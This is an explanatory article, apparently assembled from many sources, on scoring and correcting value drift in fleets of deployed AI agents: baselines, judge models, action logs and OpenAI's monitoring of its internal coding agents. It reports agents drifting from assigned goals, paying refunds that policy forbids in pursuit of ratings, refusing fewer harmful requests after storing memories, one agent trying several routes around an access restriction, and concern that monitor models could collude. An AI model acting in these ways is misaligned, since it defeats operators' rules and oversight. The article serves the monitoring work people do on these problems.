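# Scoring the alignment of deployed AI agents and correcting them when the score crosses a threshold

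## What an alignment score is and how it triggers a correction

An alignment score is a single number meant to measure how closely an AI agent's behaviour matches what its operator intended. Organisations that run many agents can compute the score from records of the agents' work, track it over time and intervene when it crosses a threshold set in advance. This intervention, called a correction, can range from clearing an agent's memory to retraining the model or stopping the agent.

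Here, an agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. Where a plain chatbot would only answer a shop customer's question, an agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, refunds the money and writes to the customer. Besides the model, an agent has standing instructions (the system prompt), a memory of earlier cases and a set of permissions. An organisation's agents form its fleet, often many copies of the same model with different tasks and memories. Agents increasingly do things that have direct effects. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of agents' tools in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

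Developers test agents before launch, but those tests do not establish how an agent will behave afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Most tests take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in real use. The paper draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and it describes both the methods and the vocabulary of monitoring as nascent.

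### What can change after launch

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns during training. An agent's behavior can change even if its operator leaves the weights untouched for months, because its instructions, memory, tools and incoming requests also shape what it does.

In one well-documented case, users complained for about two months in early 2026 that the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. The cause was changes to the software around the models, not the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 to make the agent faster. A second change, on March 26, was supposed to clear the agent's older thinking once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at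 every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Anthropic explained in an engineering post that on April 16 it added an instruction to be less wordy, which, together with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the reported problems. InfoQ (2026) adds that many staff were using different builds from the public, and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. But Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 files from real sessions and found that the agent was researching less before it edited. These findings concern a loss of skill, but the same causes can also produce value drift, which is a lasting change in the goals or rules that an agent's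 behaviour serves.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any retraining. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation, without retraining it, and asked it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten questions give only a coarse measure, and this was one simulated agent on a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-72B. But in a separate test with hand-written memories, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had been rewarded in the past, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories.

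The ratings matter as well as the stored cases. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) seeded agents' memories with misleading entries and asked related questions over three rounds. When a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and marked down careful answers, the share of unsafe responses from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, rose from 83% to 90%. Without that feedback, it went from 82% to 81%. The final gap is about ten of the 108 questions, and both figures start high because of the seeded entries. Digital Today relays an IBM executive's account of a deployed customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, but this is an anecdote about an unnamed company and should carry little weight.

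Tools and inputs change too. A supplier may update the payment system that an agent calls, or the agent may write a tool for one job and reuse it where it is unsafe. Customers start asking about products that did not exist when the agent launched. The model's supplier may also replace it with a new version under the same product name, which changes the weights without the operator doing anything.

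### The loop in five steps

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 customer-service agents. All are copies of one model and work under one written refund policy, but each serves its own customers, keeps its own memory and can issue refunds without asking a person. In some of them the habit that Shao and colleagues observed takes hold, and they begin to pay refunds that the policy forbids. The company is invented. It would run the following loop, say once a week:

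1. Record behaviour. The company stores each agent's conversations, its tool calls and every refund, with the reason the agent gave.
2. Compute a score. A program samples each agent's cases, measures such things as the share of refunds that the policy allows, and turns the measurements into a number from 0 to 100.
3. Compare the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 80, an agent at 86 carries on and an agent at 74 raises an alarm.
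4. Correct. The company might suspend the agent's permission to pay refunds and delete the memories that link refunds to high ratings.
5. Check the result. The company scores new cases and has a person read some of them, to see whether the forbidden refunds have stopped and whether the agent still pays the customers who are owed money.

Step five is easy to leave out once the alarm has stopped, but it is still needed. The alarm would also stop if the agent refused every refund, because it would then issue no forbidden ones. If nothing improves after the company clears the agent's memory, the problem probably had another cause, perhaps a changed tool, or there was no drift to begin with.

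*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a small version of such a loop. Its software compares each prompt with stored examples of good and bad task patterns, computes one drift score and sorts it into an aligned, neutral or deviation band. The thresholds between the bands come from only 100 synthetic prompts. A deviation produces an alert that displays the matching example. Users then label the alert true or false, and a retraining command uses their labels to propose a new set of examples, which the software tests against the old set. This last step improves the detector, but a company would also need to check whether the agent's behaviour has recovered.

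### Alarms, misses and the base rate

A threshold is the value of a score at which a response begins. It usually applies to the level of the score, but it can also apply to how fast the score changes. For example, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alert when its entropy measure rises by more than 0.001 nats (a unit of entropy) per step. For safety-critical systems, it proposes a threshold of half that or less.

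Any threshold will sometimes flag an agent that has not drifted (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that has (a miss). The number of each error depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all agents that have drifted, whatever their scores.

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 agents have drifted this week, and the score falls below the threshold for 90% of the drifted agents and 5% of the sound ones. The 5% is the false-alarm rate.

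| | Agent has drifted | Agent has not drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Score below threshold: alarm | Correct alarm: 90 agents | False alarm: 495 agents |
| Score above threshold: no alarm | Miss: 10 agents | Correct silence: 9,405 agents |

The company now has 585 alarms, of which 90, or about 15%, point to real drift. If it suspended refunds at every alarm, it would restrict more than five sound agents for each drifted one, and the sound agents' customers would wait for money they are owed. The ten drifted agents that raised no alarm would go on paying refunds. The company knows the table's row totals because it knows which agents raised an alarm, but it can fill in the columns only by investigating agents, including some that raised none.

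Published tables of this kind can look much better. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation with 17 agents in which all ten sound agents passed and all seven with injected drift raised the strongest alarm. The two groups were fairly easy to separate because the injected drift was between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, while the sound agents stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 of it. The base rate of drift was also high, at 41%. Even so, the result depended on how the designers calibrated the threshold. With an alternative method, three sound agents raised a mild alarm and one drifted agent raised only a mild alarm.

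### Why operators want one number

Reading every conversation would take too many people. If each of the 10,000 agents handles 50 conversations a day and a person needs two minutes for each, the company needs about 2,000 full-time readers. Machine review is expensive too. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the cost of storing every model call and tool call, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers (models that check outputs for policy violations), which at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for what looked risky. Reviewers can use a score in the same way across a fleet, to decide which agents to read first. Their time is scarce, and analysts in security operations centres, which Srikumar and Nguyen use as a comparison, already face thousands of alerts a day.

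An alarm also needs a written rule. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives a typical one, which is to pause the rollout if staff override the system's output 30% of the time. With such a rule, night-shift staff can act without calling a meeting, and an auditor can later check whether they followed it.

Managers and auditors also want to see a trend, and the figures they already have can mislead them. In a survey of more than 2,500 leaders, covered in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The figure was 81% among firms that reported fully mature safeguards. Sinch, the communications company that commissioned the survey, attributes the higher figure to better monitoring, which finds failures sooner. That may well be right, but the results could also mean that those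 firms had worse agents or used them for riskier work. The number of rollbacks depends both on how often agents fail and on how closely the company monitors them. A score computed the same way every month, on the same kind of sample, at least keeps the monitoring constant.

Most alignment scores are composite scores, which lose information by combining several measurements into one number. Suppose that the refund company averages speed, courtesy and compliance with policy, and that an agent has 90 on each. Once the refund habit sets in, customers get their money at once and are delighted, so speed rises to 97 and courtesy to 98, while compliance drops to 75. The average is still 90. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes its own score, the Goal Drift Index, acknowledges that drift has more than one dimension and that an agent's meaning can shift while its vocabulary stays the same. A single number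 also leaves out the cause of the drift. Two agents at 74 may need different corrections, one because of a corrupted memory and the other because of a faulty payment tool, so the company has to keep the separate measurements even if only the total triggers the alarm.

### Published indices and laboratory monitoring

Two bodies of work are relevant here, and they overlap less than one might expect. The first consists of published indices that produce a numerical score, including the Goal Drift Index, the Agent Stability Index, which Rath tested only in simulation (*Agent Drift*, 2026), and the Viability Index (*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, 2026).

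The other is the monitoring that AI laboratories describe for agents inside their own companies. Language models called judge models read an agent's record and rate or flag it, often by level of severity. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* outlines the usual arrangement, in which the judge model reviews transcripts after the fact, and people examine what it flags and decide how to respond. Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of this sort for internal use of Claude Code in its February 2026 risk report, and OpenAI also monitors its internal agents.

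A severity level describes a single episode, whereas an index describes an agent over a period. The refund company could turn severity levels into an index by counting serious flags per thousand conversations, but it would then have to decide how many minor breaches equal one serious breach.

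## Deciding what counts as drift and choosing a baseline

Suppose the refund company's average score falls from 86 to 79 in a week, and its log contains more refunds that the judge model marks as forbidden. The cause could be value drift, with the agents now paying refunds because refunds earn good ratings. But the agents might also be trying to apply the policy and getting it wrong, for example because an updated tool returns dates in a new format and they miscount the days since purchase. A faulty kettle might have brought in thousands of borderline claims, a type of case on which the agents have always made mistakes. Or the judge model's supplier might have changed it, so that it now marks down refunds it would have accepted a week ago.

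The log looks much the same in all four situations, but the company should respond differently to each. Deleting memories will not fix a date format, and if only the judge has changed, the agents need no correction.

| What changed | Test | Result that points to this change |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The current judge re-rates old records that people have already labelled | The ratings of the old records move |
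| The tasks | The current agent replays a fixed set of cases | The fixed cases come out as before, although the live score has fallen |
| The agent's skill | The agent works under a rule and, in a separate run, under the opposite rule | It breaks both, often while stating the rule correctly |
| The agent's values | The same pair of runs | It keeps one rule and breaks the opposite one |

The judge comes first because the other tests usually rely on its ratings.

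### Ruling out the judge and the tasks

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have labelled once. The current judge re-rates an anchor at regular intervals between live items. The agents cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. Li runs one statistical test on the live ratings and another on the anchors. If only the live test raises an alarm, Li attributes it to a change in the system. If the anchor test also raises an alarm, either before the live one or within a set window after it, Li concludes that the judge has changed, because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. Under this rule, real drift that starts at the same time stays hidden until someone repairs the judge.

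Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, not on agents' records. It correctly identified a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt, which also distorted the live ratings, was harder to identify, and on the chatbot answers the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating a 5% significance test on a rolling window after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

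A judge can change in ways that an average does not reveal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judge models rate the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, although developers often assume that newer judges are harsher. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while its written comments still described each proposal individually. Zhang and Yang recommend a conversion formula if all ratings have moved by a similar amount. If the order of the items has changed, they recommend re-rating the old records with the new judge, because no formula can restore the order. They advise against deploying a judge that no longer separates good from bad. An audit of about 200 ratings can tell these cases apart, but it needs items from the agents' own field,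 because the same Mistral judge still distinguished between items in code review.

If the judge is sound, the company can replay stored cases. It gives the current agent, say, 500 old requests with simulated payments and compares the outcomes with those of last month's version. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for this, the probability that the two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

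D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome the version chooses, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 15 of the 500 requests end differently, D is 3%, and a person can read those 15. Some will differ by chance, so the company also needs to know how often the same version chooses different outcomes for the same request. *RADE* acknowledges that D cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. If the agent refused a request both times but now gives the customer a false reason, D would not count the change.

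If the replayed cases come out as before, the agents are probably the same and the mix of tasks has changed. The company can check this by comparing scores within each type of request. This comparison can also help detect a decline limited to one type. When Li simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

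The replay has to include the agent's current memory, tools and instructions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions about values with how agents built on the same models acted on equivalent tasks. The models and agents could prioritize different values, and the agents' priorities also shifted with the surrounding software and the skill files they loaded. Testing only the bare model would therefore miss some of the drift that matters, including the refund habit, which is stored in the agent's memory.

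The comparison should also allow for more than one correct way of doing a task, since an agent might check the order before the policy or the reverse. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines drift against a set of acceptable runs. Drift begins at the first step from which the agent's run no longer matches any of them. The paper also separates one-off missteps, which are unlikely to recur when the agent repeats the task, from causes that persist, such as a malicious document still in the mailbox. Only a persistent cause fits the idea of value drift as a lasting change, so it is worth repeating a failed case a few times to see whether the failure recurs.

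### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that later work builds on in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment firm, and its system prompt gives it a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. In each simulated quarter it buys and sells stocks. It also receives news articles and emails that favour the competing goal of profit, but none contains a direct instruction to change course.

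Drift through actions is the difference in the share of the budget that the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks between a baseline run without pressure and a run with pressure. If the agent puts 80% of the budget into those stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score is 0.2. This partly controls for skill, because an agent that is bad at the task should do badly in both runs.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each run with 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Explicit instructions to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift, but they were less effective when the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary means before returning to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16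 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through actions in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few stocks it should have. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action, so a monitor that counts only forbidden actions would miss much of it.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main explanation. Filling the history with examples of the agent responding in nonsense produced more drift. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

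Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did. But when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the trading tests. In a second environment, where agents set the order of emergency room patients, most models recovered from the inherited drift. Each setting had only five or ten runs, and results varied considerably between them, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the overall pattern. Inherited drift is most concerning for companies whose agents hand cases to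 one another or start from a predecessor's notes.

Some of these failures are hard to classify. In the version with a temporary goal, several models recognised that the goal had changed back to profit and invested each new budget accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully elsewhere. It could equally be poor execution of a goal that the agent still had. GPT-5-mini drifted under the original wording but adhered consistently under a clearer prompt that mentioned existing holdings.

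The paired test in the table separates skill from values more cleanly. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row under a written rule. The rule in one experiment was to anonymise user records, and in the other to leave them unaltered. The code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule applied. Since both versions require roughly the same skill, a large difference in results suggests a preference.

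GPT-5 mini showed such a difference. When the rule favoured speed over security checks, the model began with no violations but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to move towards privacy and security under pressure, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues also found a likely failure of skill. Two models broke a rule that favoured convenience increasingly often even without pressure, but a judge model that looked for openly planned violations did not confirm them.

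These agents often broke a rule to be safer, such as by refusing to write passwords into the code. This is still drift from the operator's instruction, but an operator would want to know about it for different reasons than a leak of customer data. The newest models in these goal-drift tests date from late 2025, and the tests gave agents an unusually stark choice between two goals. The tests show that drift can occur but don't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

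Before the company concludes that an agent's values have changed, it should also check whether the rule reached the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an intention that has dropped out of the agent's context from one that is still there but attached to the wrong object. A refund agent might have lost the policy from its context, or it might have the policy and apply the terms for kettles to a laptop. Restoring the missing text and rerunning the case would fix the first problem but not the second.

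### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

Agents can also change themselves as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it keeps memory or other information between turns, and self-evolving if it updates that information itself while running and the updates can affect its later behaviour. The refund agent that learned from its ratings is self-evolving.

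Shao and colleagues found harmful self-change, which they call "misevolution", in several parts of an agent. After a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and it neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter or so. A score based only on completed harm would therefore understate how much the agent's tendency to refuse had fallen.

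In another test, eight models built tools for a harmless job and then faced a similar but more sensitive one. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely, either because the new tool had a vulnerability or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Automatically optimising an agent's workflow reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% without changing the underlying model. The resulting workflow only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

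Stored lessons can make an agent less safe even when they contain nothing harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks, and unsafe behaviour rose in all seven. On one web benchmark, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When agents updated their memory continuously, the increase came early, and no model returned to its starting level. To rule out the effect of longer prompts, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length, and the rates stayed close to their starting levels. The likely explanation is that agents learn how to act from memories of completed tasks, but not when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also made the agents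 refuse more harmless requests.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lost abilities they had already mastered when they updated their workflows, skills, models or memories. So even if the company finds that a memory update preceded the fall in the score, it can't tell from this whether the agent's values or abilities changed. It still has to run the paired test, and it needs a reliable baseline for comparison.

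### Four possible baselines

Whether an agent looks sound can depend on the choice of baseline. In *Recursive Governance*, three sound agents raised an alarm under only one of the two calibration methods.

An agent's first interactions are the easiest baseline to collect. The Agent Stability Index, for example, uses the first 20. But if an agent breaks a rule in 5% of cases, there is a 36% chance that 20 interactions contain no violation, and its later violations would then look like drift even though its behavior hadn't changed. It is worse to miss violations that were there from the start. An agent that pays forbidden refunds from its first day will match its baseline as long as it keeps paying them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between personas with assigned values and measured change from each persona's first two conversations. By its strict measure,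 only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. These low figures don't rule out values that were wrong from the start, which is the failure the title refers to. For self-evolving agents, the company should take the sample before any memory builds up, because much of the damage that Zhao and colleagues measured came early.

A fixed reference test avoids this problem if people have decided in advance what the right answers are. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. But the company will not always know about such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive.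 So the test should also run on a schedule, and through the same route that customers use. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the average score that Grok 4 gave one pseudo-scientific prompt on its website rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks without a documented new version, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8.

Frozen test sets become outdated as products, customers and fraud change. An agent can mishandle this year's subscriptions and still pass a test written about last year's kettles. *RADE* therefore keeps the frozen set so that results stay comparable over time, and adds a fresh set drawn from changed conditions to check whether those results still matter.

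Of the four, only a written specification, such as the refund policy, directly states what the company wants, so it can show that an agent was wrong from the beginning. But if the policy allows refunds for goods "damaged on arrival", two judges may disagree about whether a dented box counts, and the apparent drift may then come from their different interpretations. The agent also has to interpret the text, as GPT-5-mini's improvement under the clearer trading prompt illustrates. The company can reduce the problem by attaching examples of decided cases to each rule and adding new ones when reviewers disagree.

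Finally, the company can compare each agent with the rest of the fleet. This works well when one agent has a corrupted memory and its neighbours do not, and it avoids flagging an agent for a wave of kettle claims that affects every agent. But if the supplier updates the model behind all 10,000 agents, they may all change in the same way, and none will stand out. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) offers a partial remedy from medical monitoring. Each hospital has its own monitor for a shared model, and a severity score is based on how many monitors detect drift at the same time. Because each monitor checks for change over time at its own site, a common shift triggers many alarms instead of none.

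The refund company should define correct behaviour by its policy and measure the agent against it using a fixed test with human-approved answers. Comparing the agent with its own history and with the fleet is useful for locating a change, but neither comparison can show that the behaviour is acceptable.

### When the intended behaviour changes

On 1 October the company extends its return period from 30 to 60 days. Agents that follow the new policy will pay more refunds and move away from the September baseline. That distance is now a sign that they are working properly, and an agent that has not changed is at fault. Menon and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they rewrote the goal in the system prompt halfway through a simulation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

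The company can handle such changes with versioned baselines. Each version records the policy, the reference cases and their correct answers, the judge and its scoring prompt, the agent's model, instructions and tools, and the date the version takes effect. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes labeling every scored interaction with the version of the policy and evidence in force at the time. A refund on day 45 is then scored as a violation if it was made in September and as correct if it was made in October. When the version changes, the company can score a few hundred cases under both the old and new versions to see how much of the jump in the score comes from the new rule. It should also verify the model version where it can, because the supplier may not be serving the model named in compliance documents (*Silent Updates*, 2026).

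A change in what users want does not always justify changing the baseline. Customers may prefer shorter replies, and the company can agree to that, but customers also liked the refunds that the company had forbidden. A shift in ratings or requests is a reason to reconsider the policy, but the baseline should change only after someone with the authority to change the policy decides to do so.

Resetting the baseline often can hide gradual drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1% in safety compliance per generation would add up to about 40% after 50 generations. Although this loss was calculated rather than measured, it shows why an agent should not be compared only with its previous version, since each step would look harmless. The company should keep the earliest approved baseline and continue to run the cases from it whose correct answers have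 not changed.

Some systems reset their baselines automatically. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a platform for coordinating agents, compares each judge's current scores with a reference distribution and suspends a judge that has drifted too far. If at least half of the judges drift at once, it resets the reference using a held-out set of evaluation cases. This is safer than accepting recent behaviour as normal. But judges that drift together may share a cause, such as a supplier's update, and a person should find that cause before the system replaces the old reference.

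The team that runs the agents should propose a baseline reset, and the person responsible for the refund policy and someone from outside that team should approve it. The operating team has an interest in the outcome because a new baseline can make its open alarms disappear. Approval should come with a written reason, the results under both the old and new baselines, and a list of unresolved alarms, which stay open until someone has explained them.

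## Collecting evidence from a fleet

Once the refund company has a baseline, it needs evidence of what its agents are doing now. It can use action logs, judge models, the agents' written reasoning, test tasks, measurements inside the model, and complaints. These sources differ widely in cost, and each misses different problems.

### Action logs

An action log lists every tool call with its arguments and result. A short program can check each refund in the log against the purchase date, the price and the return period. The check takes almost no compute per refund, and its result doesn't change when a supplier updates a model. The company should use this kind of check for every rule that depends only on a date, an amount or a permission.

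Storage costs more, and some of the data may be unavailable. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that records of an agent's work are spread across parties that do not share them. For instance, the refund company's payment provider may hold details that never appear in the company's own log.

A log shows what an agent did but often not why. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many highly destructive actions would be obvious in a log, but an honest mistake can look the same as deliberately poor work. For example, a refund marked "damaged on arrival" looks the same whether the customer reported a crack or the agent invented one to get a good rating.

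### Judge models that read whole records

A person or a judge model has to read the conversation to tell those two refunds apart. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge its own coding agents. The model reviews everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level. People investigate the serious cases.

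*How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, reports that monitoring covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of records over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Tarre writes that the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, whereas the researcher writes that higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes.

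OpenAI reported all of these figures itself. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than about one record in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. Some of those alerts came from deliberate tests, so the rate in ordinary work was lower still. The missing 0.1% could be 20,000 records or more, and most of it comes from bespoke or local setups, which may well differ from the rest.

Whole records can also reveal the cause of a problem. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged this behavior. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

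The monitor's miss rate is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. This is good evidence about the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases (at 95% confidence). With 200 reports, the limit would be 1.5%. The comparison can't measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour that employees don't notice, because a case that both overlook appears on neither list. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor caught every case in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real deployment in several respects.

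One reader of the researcher's post called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor would probably see the planning because the models' reasoning was readable and they seemed unable to control it.

Another reader objected to using OpenAI's latest model to monitor itself, because if that model began to scheme, it might not report its own copies. The author agreed that collusion is a concern that OpenAI needs to measure, but still preferred the most capable models as monitors, partly because the main problem so far was agents obsessed with completing the task. The author added that several monitors, including older models, read every record. Using several monitors helps only if they fail independently, and another comment warned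 that small models distilled from a newer one might inherit its faults. The refund company can at least buy its judge and its agents from different suppliers.

### How judge models err

People also disagree about agents' records, so some of the apparent judge error is ambiguity in the standard. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labelled each of 160 agent records as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80% of them. A single person's label matched the GPT-5.4 judge's 78% of the time, and where the two people agreed, the judge's label matched theirs 85% of the time. A newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 interactions in *DailySafe* (2026). That test used everyday conversations with images, and the human auditors re-examined the disagreements, which may have moved some labels towards the judge's. Judges can also score too high. In *Agent-ValueBench*,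 the judge and the human raters agreed on 91.8% of rubric items, and when they differed, the judge had most often given full credit for a criterion that was only partly met.

High agreement can also be almost meaningless. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based check on whether tool results supported the answers in 1,917 agent records. The two agreed on 77.6% of the records. But the check accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so accepting answers at random at those rates would have produced about 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. Forbidden refunds are also rare, so a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on nearly every refund.

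Judges disagree most where the standard needs interpretation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' ratings of the same chatbot answers. The judges agreed more about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Most of the judges were small or older models, but the problem is relevant to the refund company because applying a return policy is more like assessing financial advice than recognising a threat.

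Small changes in wording can also change a judge's verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Averaged over six models, rewording alone moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points. Rewording the policy can have the same effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a judge's verdict on an agent that scraped a competitor's prices changed from unsafe to safe when "must not" became "is prohibited from", even though this made the policy neither stricter nor more lenient.

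An earlier opinion can also sway a judge. The four judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) were right in 70% to 76% of cases when they worked alone, but they often abandoned correct answers when the prompt mentioned another verdict. In the most extreme result, from a small dataset, Qwen3-235B abandoned 36 of its 47 correct answers. Verdicts attributed to a human expert had the largest effect, and those attributed to another judge model had the smallest, though still substantial, effect. If the refund company has a cheap judge pass suspicious cases to a better one, it should not show the second judge the first one's verdict.

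Judges make some errors that are specific to agents' records. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer records and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist or wrong values in tool calls. For example, a judge might approve a well-argued refund that went to the wrong order number. A program that compares the order number in the conversation with the one in the log would catch this error.

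Updating a judge model can change its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new judge versions on essay scoring. Severity shifted in all five pairs, but in no consistent direction, even within one model family. An update also changes which cases are rated worst or best. When Zhang and Yang replaced three judges with their successors, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, although some would have changed anyway because a judge doesn't always repeat its scores. After an update, a company that has people read the worst-rated conversations would send them a rather different set.

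### Correcting the flag rate

If the company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall rate of flags, though not the individual verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two figures, which the company can estimate from cases that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of forbidden refunds that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of permitted refunds that it leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

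observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

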